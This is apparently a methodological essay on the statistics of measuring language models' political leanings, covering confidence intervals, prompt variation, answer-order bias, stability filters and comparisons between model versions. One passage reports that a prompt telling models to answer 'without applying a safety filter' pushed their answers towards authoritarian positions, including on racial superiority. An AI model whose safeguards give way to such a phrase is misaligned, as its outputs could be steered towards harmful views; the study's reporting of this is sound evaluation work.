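The run interval supports only the claim that the same snapshot, given the same two questionnaires again with the same settings, would very probably average further left in French. The item interval includes zero, so these data do not establish that the model would also be further left in French on a different set of economic statements.

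The item interval is wide because the shift is uneven across items. If all 18 items had moved by the same amount, −0.073 points each, every resample would have given −1.312 and the interval would have had no width. A standard error of 1.05 implies that the items' shifts have a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, more than three times the size of the average shift. At least one item must have moved to the right, since some resamples were above zero.

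More runs would hardly narrow this interval, because the random-draw noise left in the item averages accounts for only about 2% of the variance between resamples. With endless runs, the standard error would fall from 1.05 to about 1.04.

This pattern extends beyond Mistral Large. Levy Yeyati and colleagues report 30 language differences across five models, two axes and three language pairs. By the same calculation, the run interval excludes zero for 19 of them, and one more is too close to call. The item interval excludes zero for only 11, all among the 19.

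Even those 11 need some caution, because a percentile interval from 18 items is about 10% too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against the standard normal-curve intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. The correction matters for GPT-3.5, whose economic score was 2.125 points further right in Spanish than in English. The published item interval for that difference runs from 0.22 to 4.47, but using the larger multiple of the standard error appropriate for 18 items would widen it to about −0.2 to 4.5, which includes zero.

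GPT-3.5's shift depended on the wording of the statements, which item resampling cannot detect because it redraws them only in their existing wording. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the statements by machine-translating them into German and back, the difference fell from 2.125 to −0.031. It was also absent on a second questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test.

Rewording had the opposite result for Mistral Large. The French–English difference was −1.750 with a machine-translated French questionnaire and −1.531 with reworded statements in both languages. The item interval for the machine translation, −3.25 to −0.19, just excludes zero. It overlaps almost completely with the interval for the official version, so the two results do not conflict, although only one of them is statistically significant. The difference was leftward in all three versions of the same 18 items,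 which is some evidence that its direction does not depend on phrasing, but no evidence about other items.

### Spread over scenarios in PoliticsBench

A standard deviation in a published table can describe variation across questions or across runs, and the text does not always make clear which. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had eight models play through 20 political scenarios, such as a vote on a higher minimum wage or a city that installs surveillance cameras. Each scenario has four stages, and three language models judge the answers on ten values. Two of these judges are also among the eight models tested. The score runs from −100 for the right to +100 for the left, the reverse of the Political Compass.

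Grok had a mean of −7.81 and a standard deviation of 30.83. The standard deviation measures how much its scores varied across the 20 scenarios, not between repeated runs, so it doesn't show that Grok lands on the left in one session and on the right in the next. The published p-value of 0.2715 confirms that the observations are the scenarios. Dividing 30.83 by the square root of 20 gives a standard error of 6.89, which puts the mean 1.13 standard errors from zero, and a t-test with 20 observations then gives exactly this p-value.

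Grok's scores therefore varied widely by topic. It opposed a $25 minimum wage and a carbon tax, which puts it on the right. On the surveillance cameras it defended privacy against the police, and one judge's marks over the four stages come to about +18, on the left. A model could have this profile even if it gave the same answers every time.

The 95% interval for Grok's mean over scenarios like these 20 is about −22 to +7. The interval includes zero, but that is not evidence that Grok is neutral. Khetan and Khetan report variation over stages, paraphrases and judges but no standard deviation over repeated runs, so the run-to-run variance is unknown. Repeating the 20 scenarios would provide an estimate, but most of the spread of 30.83 would remain if that spread comes from the topics.

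Other figures for Grok in the same paper do not match. The text also gives its score as −22.7, and a table of scores by value gives −17.84. The paper says Grok's standard deviation is nearly four times that of most other models, but this is true for only two of the seven, GPT (8.13) and the base version of Qwen (8.22), and DeepSeek's was 25.38. A single score quoted for Grok from this benchmark is ambiguous unless the writer identifies which one it is.

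### Whether the items are a sample

Levy Yeyati and colleagues use their item intervals to judge whether a difference is spread broadly over the axis or comes from a few statements. They do not present the intervals as ordinary sampling uncertainty, because the Political Compass is a fixed list, not a sample from a population of political statements.

Researchers who evaluate other abilities of language models disagree about the same point. Suppose a model always solves the same 50 of 100 problems and always fails the rest. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers this score free of sampling noise, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems and give 50 again. In a similar example, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares such a model with one that solves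 52 of the 100. Wang does not consider the second model reliably better, because either score would typically change by about five with another 100 questions of the same kind.

Ye and Wang are both right, because they want to measure different things. Ye wants to measure performance on a published list of questions, which is what matters to someone auditing that list or comparing two models on it. Wang accepts this goal only when the particular questions matter, as in a driving theory test whose questions are public. Otherwise, Wang argues, people care about the ability behind the answers.

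Miller takes the same side as Wang and asks the analyst to imagine the questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population". The variance of an average score over n questions, each answered K times, then has two parts:

variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Repeating the test increases K, which shrinks only the second part of the variance. In Miller's example, where the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one answer per question to two cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds. If the questions are fixed, the first part drops out because it is not an error.

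Psychologists had this argument about words and sentences decades earlier. In 1973 Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which researchers test a few words and then generalise to the whole language as if the choice of words could not have affected the result. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies Clark's criticism to mathematics tests for language models. The software library *evalci* (2026), which computes intervals from a table of scores per item, treats each result as an estimate of a population quantity. A tester who uses it on political answers therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the questions represent a larger population of questions.

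Pooling all answers into one sample gives intervals of the wrong width, whether the aim is to generalise to new questions or to describe results on a fixed set. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems five times each. Pooling the 495 results per model produced intervals that were typically about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set. The five results for a problem were usually identical, so they gave far less information about new problems than results from five separate problems would. Treating four runs of the Political Compass's 18 economic items as 72 independent answers would be the same mistake.

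In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US standards agency NIST distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", on the questions included, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. NIST lets evaluators choose between them and asks only that they state their choice. Mistral Large's two intervals reflect the same distinction in a political test.

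The lack of random sampling is a weaker objection to item intervals than it sounds, because hardly any benchmark draws its questions at random. Zhou and colleagues, for example, took the most recent problems from a website, and they call the population behind them an idealisation. How a questionnaire departs from a random sample matters more, and the Political Compass does so in two ways that have opposite effects.

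The questionnaire's balance of topics is deliberate. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* lists seven items on one's country and the world, six on sex and five on religion, besides three larger groups. Resampling items without regard to topic changes that balance, so it may overstate how much the score would differ on another questionnaire with the same balance. Resampling within each topic would avoid this.

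All 62 items come from one source, so its phrasing and choice of issues affect every resample. This makes the interval too narrow for claims about political questions in general. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measures this problem with mathematics questions. As the questions came from fewer sources, the ordinary interval kept nearly the same width, but the share of cases in which it contained the right value fell from 99% to 54%. When several sources are available, a tester can resample whole sources instead of items. This doesn't work with a single source, because the data contain no information about how much sources differ.

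Results can differ a lot from one set of questions to another. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared eight models on Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, and on 48 real Swiss referenda. On Smartvote, the models generally agreed most with parties of the left. On the referenda, five of the eight agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. Average agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, while agreement with the centre-right FDP fell by 6. Some of the fall comes from the change from four answer options to yes or no, but that change does not easily explain the shift towards the centre. Resampling Smartvote's items would not have predicted this shift.

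Which interval to use for a political test depends on the claim. "Mistral Large scores further left on the French Political Compass than on the English one" is a claim about a fixed list of statements, so the run interval is enough. "Mistral Large is further left in French" is a claim about political questions in general, and an item interval that includes zero is a good reason not to make it. An item interval that excludes zero removes only the worry that a few odd statements produced the difference, so the claim still needs to be tested with a second questionnaire.

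### Which unit to redraw

Each row of the table assumes that the tester has collected several of the units named on the right.

| Question | Unit to resample |
|---|---|
| Would this score recur if the same test were repeated? | Complete runs |
| Does this score depend on a few statements? | Items, each with all its runs |
| Does a difference between two languages or models depend on a few statements? | Items, each with its answers from both sides |
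| Would the score hold under other instructions or wordings? | Prompt versions |
| Would the score hold on other political tests? | Questionnaires |
| Do language models in general lean this way? | Models |

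## Varying the prompt as well as repeating it

If every run uses the same prompt, the results don't show how the score would change with a different one. To find out, a tester has to write several versions of the prompt and run the test with each.

Suppose a questionnaire has two equally sensible wordings, A and B. A model averages −5.8 on the economic axis with A and −4.2 with B, and its runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 with either. A hundred runs with A give a standard error of 0.05 and a 95% interval from −5.9 to −5.7. A hundred runs with B give an interval from −4.3 to −4.1. Each interval is correct for its own wording, but neither contains −5.0, the average over both. More runs would only narrow the intervals around the same values. Fraser exposed a problem of this kind with just two versions of the ChatGPT prompt by reversing the order of the parties.

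### The law of total variance

The total variance of a score is the average variance within a prompt plus the variance between the prompts' averages. In symbols:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

Here C is the coordinate, s is the prompt, E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "given". In the example, the variance within each wording is 0.5², or 0.25. The averages for the two wordings each lie 0.8 from the overall average of −5.0, so the variance between wordings is 0.8², or 0.64. The total variance is 0.89, and 72% of it comes from the choice of wording, which repeated runs of a single wording would not measure.

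Wording can also affect scores more than random variation between runs in real tests. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the English statements by translating them into German and back, the economic coordinates of four of their five models moved 0.906 to 2.469 points to the right. With the original wording, the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.70. They collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

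The answers to individual items still looked similar across the two English versions, with a correlation of 0.92. But a correlation can stay high when many answers shift in the same direction, so it does not guarantee a stable coordinate.

### How many prompts and how many runs

The score from one run is the overall average, plus a deviation due to the prompt, plus a deviation due to the random draw. A tester who uses m prompts with n runs each averages over m prompt deviations but over mn random ones. If the deviations are independent, the variance of the average is

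prompt variance / m + run variance / (mn)

and its square root is the standard error. The table applies this to 100 runs, again with standard deviations of 0.8 between prompts and 0.5 between runs.

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Prompt variance / m | Run variance / (mn) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.6400 | 0.0025 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.1280 | 0.0025 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.0320 | 0.0025 | 0.19 |
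| 100 | 1 | 0.0064 | 0.0025 | 0.09 |

Every row needs the same number of requests. With a single prompt, even a million runs would leave the standard error at 0.80. The tester would not notice this, because the standard error calculated from the runs alone is 0.05, which gives a margin of 0.10. An interval that narrow would contain the average over prompts only about one time in ten.

To calculate the standard error for 20 prompts with five runs each, the tester averages the five runs of each prompt, then divides the standard deviation of the 20 averages by √20. In this example the standard error would be about 0.83/√20, or 0.19, and the 95% interval would extend 0.39 points on either side of the mean. Treating the 100 runs as independent would give a standard error of about 0.09, half the correct value.

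For a fixed number of runs, one run per prompt always gives the smallest standard error. It has two drawbacks, however. The tester cannot separate the two kinds of variance, and good prompts take time to write and check. If preparing a prompt costs as much as c runs, the most economical number of runs per prompt is

√c × (standard deviation between runs / standard deviation between prompts)

With the figures above and c = 64, this is 8 × 0.625, or five runs per prompt. Running each prompt several times also allows the prompt variance to be estimated. The 20 averages would have a variance of about 0.69. The random draw accounts for 0.25/5, or 0.05, of that, and the prompts account for the remaining 0.64.

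More runs per prompt make sense when the variation within a prompt is of interest. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) used 24 prompts with the same meaning and collected 25 responses to each, to compare the variation within prompts with the variation between them. Far fewer responses would have been enough to estimate only an average. With the standard deviations from the invented example, reducing the responses per prompt from 25 to five would raise the standard error from 0.165 to 0.170.

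### An experiment with 300 prompt configurations

Debevc and colleagues varied eight features of the Political Compass prompt at once. They tested four Gemma 3 and four Qwen 3 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The settings can be combined into 134,400 prompts, so the researchers drew 300 by Latin hypercube sampling. This method gives each setting of a feature a fixed share of the draws and combines the settings of different features at random. For example, each of the 14 languages appears in about 21 prompts.

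They drew 300 configurations for every combination of model, persona and numerical precision, which determines how coarsely the software rounds the model's parameters. With six persona conditions, including one with no persona, and three levels of precision, this made 5,400 configurations per model. Because the researchers read the answer probabilities directly, random sampling of answers added nothing to the error of the average. With a standard deviation of 0.8 between prompts, an average over 300 independent prompts would have a standard error of 0.05.

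Debevc and colleagues estimated how much of the variance each feature explained and expressed the result as a standard deviation in compass points. The study's text gives a numerical range only for language. For the other features, it describes the size of the effect or reports whether it was statistically detectable.

| Feature | Settings | Effect on the coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 14 | Often about 0.5 to 0.8 points, among the largest |
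| Introductory text | 6, including none | Modest for most models; a reminder that this is a political test usually moves scores slightly towards the centre |
| Wording of the instruction | 5 | Detectable on both axes in all seven models above 1 billion parameters |
| Question or options first | 2 | Always smaller than that of language |
| Answer symbols, such as A–D or 1–4 | 4 | Detectable in the same seven models, except on the social axis for Qwen 3 8B |
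| Order of options and symbols | 4 | Detectable on both axes in the same seven models |
| Length of the persona description | 2 | Longer descriptions push larger models further out; no effect below 8 billion parameters |
| Wording of the persona description | 5 | Detectable on both axes in the same seven models |

With 5,400 configurations per model, almost any real effect is detectable, even a small one. Numerical precision had the smallest effect in the larger models.

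The figure for language is a standard deviation, so the typical gap between two languages is larger. If that standard deviation is 0.5 to 0.8 points, two languages picked at random typically differ by √2 times as much, or 0.7 to 1.1 points. Particular pairs can differ more, as French and English did for GPT-3.5.

A single sentence can have a larger effect than the choice of language. One of the introductory texts told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, this text moved the social coordinate towards the authoritarian side in all 12 combinations of model and mode, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. On the answer scale from 0 to 3, average agreement rose by 1.32 for the statement on racial superiority and by 1.22 for the statement that a one-party state has advantages. Debevc and colleagues picked out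 these two items after seeing the results, so these two figures can only serve as illustrations.

The standard error of 0.05 applies only to an average over these particular settings. For generalising to languages outside the experiment, the sample size is 14, the number of languages, rather than 300. A language effect of 0.5 to 0.8 points then alone contributes 0.13 to 0.21 points to the standard error, and thousands more prompts in the same 14 languages would not reduce that contribution. The same reasoning applies to the five instruction wordings.

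### Always choosing the first option

Some models favour an option because of its position in the list or the letter attached to it. "Strongly disagree" usually comes first, so a model that always picks the first option strongly disagrees with every item. Debevc and colleagues put such a model's score at about (0, +4.36), although the wording of the items implies that the social score should be negative.

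The difference between the axes comes from how the items are worded. Agreement counts as right-wing on nine of the 18 economic items and as left-wing on the other nine, so giving the same answer to every item cancels out. On the social axis, agreement counts as authoritarian on 31 items and as libertarian on 12, which leaves 19 authoritarian items after the others cancel. The two extreme options of a social item are 0.47 points apart on average, so each is about 0.235 points from the middle. Nineteen times 0.235 is about 4.5, close to the exact figure of 4.36.

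Debevc and colleagues used four versions of the answer list to remove this artefact. The table shows which answer a model would give in each version if it followed either of two habits that ignore the question.

| Version | Always takes the first option | Always takes the letter A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |
| Options reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
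| Letters reversed | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| Both reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

Each habit produces "strongly disagree" in two versions and "strongly agree" in the other two, so the average score is about zero. The standard and options-reversed versions alone would cancel either habit. The two habits give opposite answers in each of the other two versions, so either one can be used to tell which habit a model has.

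Averaging over the four versions removes the bias towards one side, but it leaves the score closer to the centre than it would be without the habit. Suppose a model would score −6 if it answered every statement based on its content, but half of the time it picks the first option regardless of content. Those answers average out to zero over the four versions, so the model scores about −3.

Reordering the options also doesn't help with a model that agrees with any statement it is given. The model picks "agree" wherever that option appears, so its social score stays off-centre in all four versions. Detecting this bias requires changing the statements themselves, for example by adding their opposites.

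### A score near the centre

A score near the centre may mean that the model ignored the content of the statements, since random answers and position habits both average out to about zero in this design. Debevc and colleagues used two further measures to distinguish noise from moderation. One is the share of items on which the model's most likely answer was one of the two "strongly" options. The other is the share on which that answer pointed to the libertarian left, which is 50% for a model that ignores the content.

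| Gemma 3 model, economic axis | "Strongly" answers | Answers pointing left |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, no persona | 79% | 50% |
| 27B, no persona | 61% | 71% |
| 27B, told to be a centrist | 21% | 64% |

The 1B model's score is close to the centre because its strong answers in opposite directions cancel out. The 27B model in the centrist role mostly gives mild answers, as a moderate would, although they still lean left.

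Assigning personas is another way to check whether a model responds to the content of the prompt. The 12B model scored −2.73 on the economic axis without a persona, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of free markets. It must be responding to the content to move this far in the expected directions. If a model stays near the centre in every role, it probably isn't, and averaging over more prompts would make its score more precise without making it meaningful.

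### Counting only stable answers

Another way to deal with unstable answers is to leave them out. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (*Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, 2024) collected 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. These websites ask users about concrete policies and match them with parties. The researchers criticised earlier studies for examining only a model's sensitivity to the prompt or only the stability of its output, and set out to test both.

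They asked six models whether they were for or against each statement and collected 30 answers to every prompt. After discarding unclear answers, they calculated the share in favour and drew 1,000 bootstrap resamples to get a 95% interval. They counted the stance as reliable only if the interval contained neither 0.45 nor 0.55.

For example, 20 favourable answers out of 30 give an interval from about 0.50 to 0.83, which contains 0.55, so the stance fails. With 24 favourable answers, the interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.93, and the stance passes. The smallest majority that passes is 22 out of 30. A model that answered by coin toss would reach a majority that large, in either direction, about 1.6% of the time.

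The margin around 0.5 makes little difference with so few answers, since requiring only that the interval exclude 0.5 would lower the threshold from 22 to 21. With more than about 400 answers, an evenly divided model could have an interval from 0.46 to 0.54, which excludes both 0.45 and 0.55 although the model has no stance. A tester with that many answers should instead require the whole interval to lie above 0.55 or below 0.45.

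The interval covers only random variation in the answers to a single prompt, so Ceron and colleagues added tests that changed the prompt. They used six instruction templates and swapped the order of the two answer words in each. For each statement, they also tested three paraphrases, a negated version and a version with the opposite meaning. A reliable model should keep its stance across the paraphrases and reverse it for the other two versions.

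Llama 2 70B gave reliable answers to more than 80% of the statements when the researchers repeated the prompt, but it took the same stance in all six templates on only 75%. That share was 83% for GPT-3.5 and 36% for Llama 2 7B. The models had even more trouble with negation. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative when answers tend to be opposite. Between a statement and its negation, kappa averaged −0.69 for six human participants and was no lower than −0.36 for any model. A model that misses the word "not" can still give the same answer every time, so repeated runs would not reveal the error.

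These models are now old, and current ones may do much better. The procedure is still useful, especially for claims about single policies. Ceron and colleagues analysed only the statements that passed every test and concluded that only the two largest models had a reliable left-wing leaning. Those models favoured a larger welfare state but also stricter law and order, a combination that a single left–right score would not show.

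Discarding unstable answers can hide a weak but consistent tendency. A model that favours a policy 60% of the time under every prompt would pass the 30-answer test only about 9% of the time, whereas an average over all answers would preserve the tendency. The filter also keeps different statements for different models, so two models' results may be based on different sets of statements. Filtering is useful for identifying which stances a model reliably takes, but averaging over prompts is better for estimating a coordinate.

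### When the prompt decides between left and right

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. They combined ten introductions to the question with three forms of each statement: the original, a paraphrase and a version from the opposite political side. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times for every model and statement, which gave 88,110 answers. A second model classified most of the answers as agreement, disagreement or neutral.

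Their score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). For the right-wing and left-wing statements separately, they subtract the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree. They then subtract the left-wing result from the right-wing result and halve the difference. A model that agrees with everything gets 1 on both sets and so scores zero, whereas the Political Compass would place it off-centre. As on the compass, however, a score of zero does not prove that a model is moderate.

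For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, changing the prompt's introduction could move the score from one political side to the other. Llama 2 7B was moderately left-wing when asked to "give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right-wing when the prompt said "please respond to the provided statement". A study that used only one of these sentences could have repeated it thousands of times and reported a seemingly precise leaning that depended on the wording.

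The instruction-tuned models were steadier, and no introduction moved them to the right-wing side. The size of their leaning still varied, most for GPT-3.5. With one introduction, the models had to answer with a number from 1 to 5 instead of freely. For eight of the 11 models, this gave a result far from the average over the other introductions, but in no consistent direction. Testers therefore cannot correct multiple-choice scores by adding a constant, and they cannot learn what free answers would score by varying the wording of multiple-choice prompts.

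The 30 combinations count as fewer than 30 independent prompts in the prompts-by-runs formula because they share ten introductions. Averaging therefore divides the variance between introductions by ten rather than 30. The three forms of the statement were chosen deliberately, not sampled from possible phrasings.

### Which prompts belong in the average

All these designs are open to the objection that researchers choose the prompts themselves. There is no list of all reasonable ways to give a model a questionnaire, so an average over 300 prompts describes a population of prompts that the researchers invented. The design of Debevc and colleagues gives Slovenian the same weight as English, although far more people use chatbots in English. Faulborn and colleagues concede that a set of introductions designed only to measure political bias might be more valid than theirs, which also tested the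 effects of politeness and emotional appeals.

The choice of prompts can change the result. If the "safety filter" text made up a tenth of the prompts, its effect of 0.59 to 3.12 points would move the average social coordinate by 0.06 to 0.31 points. Leaving the text out would be just as defensible as including it. The standard error measures only the uncertainty about the average for the chosen kind of prompt, not the effect of this choice.

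The usual reply is that choosing a single prompt is just as arbitrary. *SEAM* (2024), a benchmark for tasks that involve several documents, describes the design choices behind prompts as "seemingly arbitrary" and draws the settings at random for each of several test sets. Using one prompt gives it a weight of 100% and all others zero, which is harder to justify than equal weights. It also leaves no way to tell how much the choice of prompt affected the score.

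This reply is a good argument against going back to a single prompt, but it does not show that any particular average is the right one. The objection is strongest when the main finding changes with the prompt. For the Llama 2 7B base model, the mix of introductions determines whether the average is left or right, so the useful result is that the score depends on the introduction. The instruction-tuned models scored as left-wing with every introduction, so no reweighting of the ten could reverse that result.

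*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote for or against real parliamentary motions under several wordings of the instruction. Here too, the overall ideological pattern was the same with every wording, although smaller models sometimes changed their vote, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely did. The study did not reword the motions, so its result provides little evidence about the effect of doing so.

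Even if a model scores on the left with all 20 of a tester's prompts, up to 14% of similar prompts could put it on the right, at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the 20 prompts are independent draws from the same population, which is rarely true of prompts that one person wrote in one sitting.

Near-copies of a prompt are a particular risk. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* excludes trivially different paraphrases because they would make the result depend on which paraphrases happened to be in the collection. If 20 prompts are really five prompts in four nearly identical versions each, the standard error in the invented example would be 0.36, as for five prompts, rather than 0.19.

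Testers can also limit their own influence on which wordings are used. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used round-trip translation, which produces new wordings mechanically, so they could not favour wordings that gave a preferred result. However, the method may change a statement's meaning, and a shift shared by four models is a reason to check for that. Human checks help, but the tester should complete them before seeing any scores.

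It also matters which part of the prompt changes. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) used 11 paraphrases per statement in 14 languages. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, these paraphrases changed only the text around each statement. They therefore test sensitivity to the instructions, while the round-trip translation tests sensitivity to the wording of the political content. A study that reports "11 paraphrases" should make clear whether it paraphrased the instructions or the political statements.

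The prompt variations that belong in the average depend on the claim being made. To describe how a model answers the English Political Compass, a tester can keep the language fixed and vary the instructions, answer symbols and option order. To describe the model's answers in general, the tester also needs to include other languages, reworded statements and free answers. For claims about what users encounter, the best prompts would come from records of real conversations, with common kinds of question weighted more heavily than rare ones. Publishing the score for every prompt lets readers who prefer another mix calculate their own average.

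## Comparing scores across model versions and dates

Saying that a new model is further left than its predecessor means comparing two scores, each with its own random error, so the difference is usually less certain than either score. A change in the prompt, the settings or the testing software can also look like a change in the model. The date of a score is sometimes unclear too. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise model cards, the information sheets that accompany models, for quoting scores on trustworthiness tests without a measurement date. The same number often carries over from one version to the next.

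### Testing a difference between two versions

A tester who wants to know whether a model has moved can proceed as follows:

1. Request both versions by their dated snapshot names, not by a product name, and store the identifier that the provider returns with each answer.
2. Use the same statements, instructions, answer format, temperature and length limit for both. If the new version does not accept an old setting, the comparison covers the model and the setting together.
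3. Interleave the runs by sending both versions' requests in random order over the same hours and days. Server conditions, or a bug in the tester's own software, then affect both versions alike.
4. Calculate the difference between the two averages and an interval for that difference.

The standard error of the difference combines the variances s₁² and s₂² of the two versions over n₁ and n₂ runs:

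standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

If two versions vary equally and are run the same number of times, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is √2 times the standard error of either average. Measuring the difference as precisely as one average therefore takes twice as many runs of each version.

For example, in the four-run data of Levy Yeyati and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged −5.282 on the English social axis with a run-to-run variance of 0.030, and GPT-5.2 averaged −6.090 with a variance of 0.151. The change is −0.81, with a standard error of √(0.030/4 + 0.151/4), or 0.21. Because there are so few runs, Welch's method for two samples with unequal variances puts the 95% interval at 2.74 standard errors on either side, or from −1.39 to −0.23. GPT-5.2 therefore probably scores as more libertarian than GPT-4o on this questionnaire.

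Checking whether the two models' separate intervals overlap would have given the wrong answer. GPT-4o's interval (−5.56 to −5.01) and GPT-5.2's (−6.71 to −5.47) overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference excludes zero. This can happen because the errors of two independent averages rarely both reach their limits in opposite directions.

The table repeats the calculation for all three languages. Negative changes are towards the left or the libertarian side.

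| Language and axis | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Change | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, economic | −5.683 | −5.714 | −0.03 | 0.28 | −0.72 to 0.65 |
| English, social | −5.282 | −6.090 | −0.81 | 0.21 | −1.39 to −0.23 |
| Spanish, economic | −5.745 | −5.808 | −0.06 | 0.19 | −0.66 to 0.53 |
| Spanish, social | −6.744 | −6.667 | +0.08 | 0.17 | −0.37 to 0.53 |
| French, economic | −6.620 | −7.433 | −0.81 | 0.14 | −1.19 to −0.44 |
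| French, social | −7.693 | −6.923 | +0.77 | 0.12 | +0.47 to +1.07 |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the social score moved towards the libertarian side in English, moved towards the authoritarian side by nearly the same amount in French, and barely changed in Spanish. GPT-5.2 was therefore more libertarian than GPT-4o only on the English test.

The English economic score changed by −0.03, but the data are compatible with a move of about 0.7 points in either direction, so they do not prove that the two versions score the same. A tester would need about 30 runs of each model to narrow this margin to 0.2 points.

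These intervals leave out the effect of wording, which in English moved the economic scores of four of the five models by more than any change in the table.

### A change that English hides

The change in score from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o depends even more on the language. In English, the economic score went from −5.651 to −5.683, a change of −0.03 with an interval from −0.62 to 0.55, so a study conducted only in English would have detected no change on this axis. In Spanish, the score fell from −3.526 to −5.745. In French, it fell from −0.870 to −6.620, a change of −5.75 with an interval from about −7.1 to −4.4.

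The French result may reflect GPT-3.5's command of French more than its politics. Its answers in French were unusually inconsistent, which can move a score towards the centre. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between its answers to the official French questionnaire and its answers to a machine translation, compared with at least 0.93 for every other combination of model and language. A poor official translation is a less likely explanation, because the gap between French and English was just as large with the machine translation.

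### Models too close to rank

The same formula applies to two models from different companies. On the English social axis, Mistral Large scored 0.064 points below GPT-4o. The standard error of that gap is 0.21, and the confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.51, so either model could be more libertarian. If the variances stayed the same, shrinking the margin of error to the size of the gap would take about 160 runs of each model. Even then, if the true gap were 0.064, the interval would exclude zero only half of the time.

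Rankings of several models often contain many pairs whose order is undetermined. The five models in the study form ten pairs, and on the English economic axis, the confidence interval for the difference in scores excludes zero only for the four pairs that include Mistral Large. The order of the other four models is therefore undetermined.

This also affects the study's main result, that four or five of the ten pairwise rankings reverse when the test is in Spanish or French instead of English. Levy Yeyati and colleagues acknowledge that a reversal between two closely placed models may be due to chance. A count of reversals is more informative if it includes only pairs whose scores are statistically distinguishable in both languages.

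### Earlier comparisons of ChatGPT versions

Weber and colleagues compared the March 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 100 runs of each. The average economic score rose from −6.59 for GPT-3.5 to −5.40 for GPT-4, and the average social score rose from −6.07 to −4.74. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard deviations are 1.01 to 1.37 for the economic change and 1.17 to 1.49 for the social change, so the scores clearly differ.

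They also used the Brunner–Munzel test, which compares the runs directly instead of their averages. A randomly chosen GPT-4 run scored to the right of a randomly chosen GPT-3.5 run about 91% of the time. They still call the reduction in bias negligible, because both models remain firmly in the libertarian left quadrant. With 100 runs, even a change that matters little in practice can be statistically clear.

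Part of this change may reflect milder answers rather than different opinions. GPT-3.5 chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" in 31% of its answers, compared with 3% for GPT-4. A model that goes from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" on many items moves towards the centre without changing sides. A comparison of versions should therefore report how often the model changed sides as well as how far its coordinate moved.

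Later studies disagree about the longer trend. In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, several of the Dortmund researchers (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They used fixed, dated model versions and several prompts, and found that newer models appeared less left-leaning. But in the English results of Levy Yeyati and colleagues, the economic scores are almost identical for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and the social scores become steadily more libertarian, from −3.87 to −5.28 to −6.09.

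Much of the disagreement could come from the different starting scores for GPT-3.5. Weber and colleagues measured it at −6.07 on the social axis, while the later study, which used a different prompt and temperature, measured it at −3.87. Later models can easily appear to move towards the centre when the trend starts at −6.07, even though they move away from it when the trend starts at −3.87. Both trends may be correct for their own procedures, but neither shows which way OpenAI's models are moving in general.

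Different versions can also share a product name, so scores recorded only under "GPT-3.5" may mix results from more than one version. *"Turning right"?* used bootstrapping on more than 3,000 Political Compass tests of several ChatGPT versions and found a statistically significant shift to the right, although all versions stayed in the libertarian left quadrant. According to ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right*, the versions included two snapshots of GPT-3.5, from June and November.

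### How many comparisons raise the chance of a false finding

A 95% interval excludes zero by chance in 5% of cases in which there is no real difference. With several comparisons, the chance of at least one such false finding grows. For k independent comparisons it is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

which gives 26% for six comparisons, 64% for 20 and 95% for 60. Five models in three languages on two axes allow exactly 60 comparisons between models. If all the models were identical, about three of these would still look like real differences. (Comparisons that share a model are not independent, so the 95% is only approximate, but the expected number of three is unaffected.)

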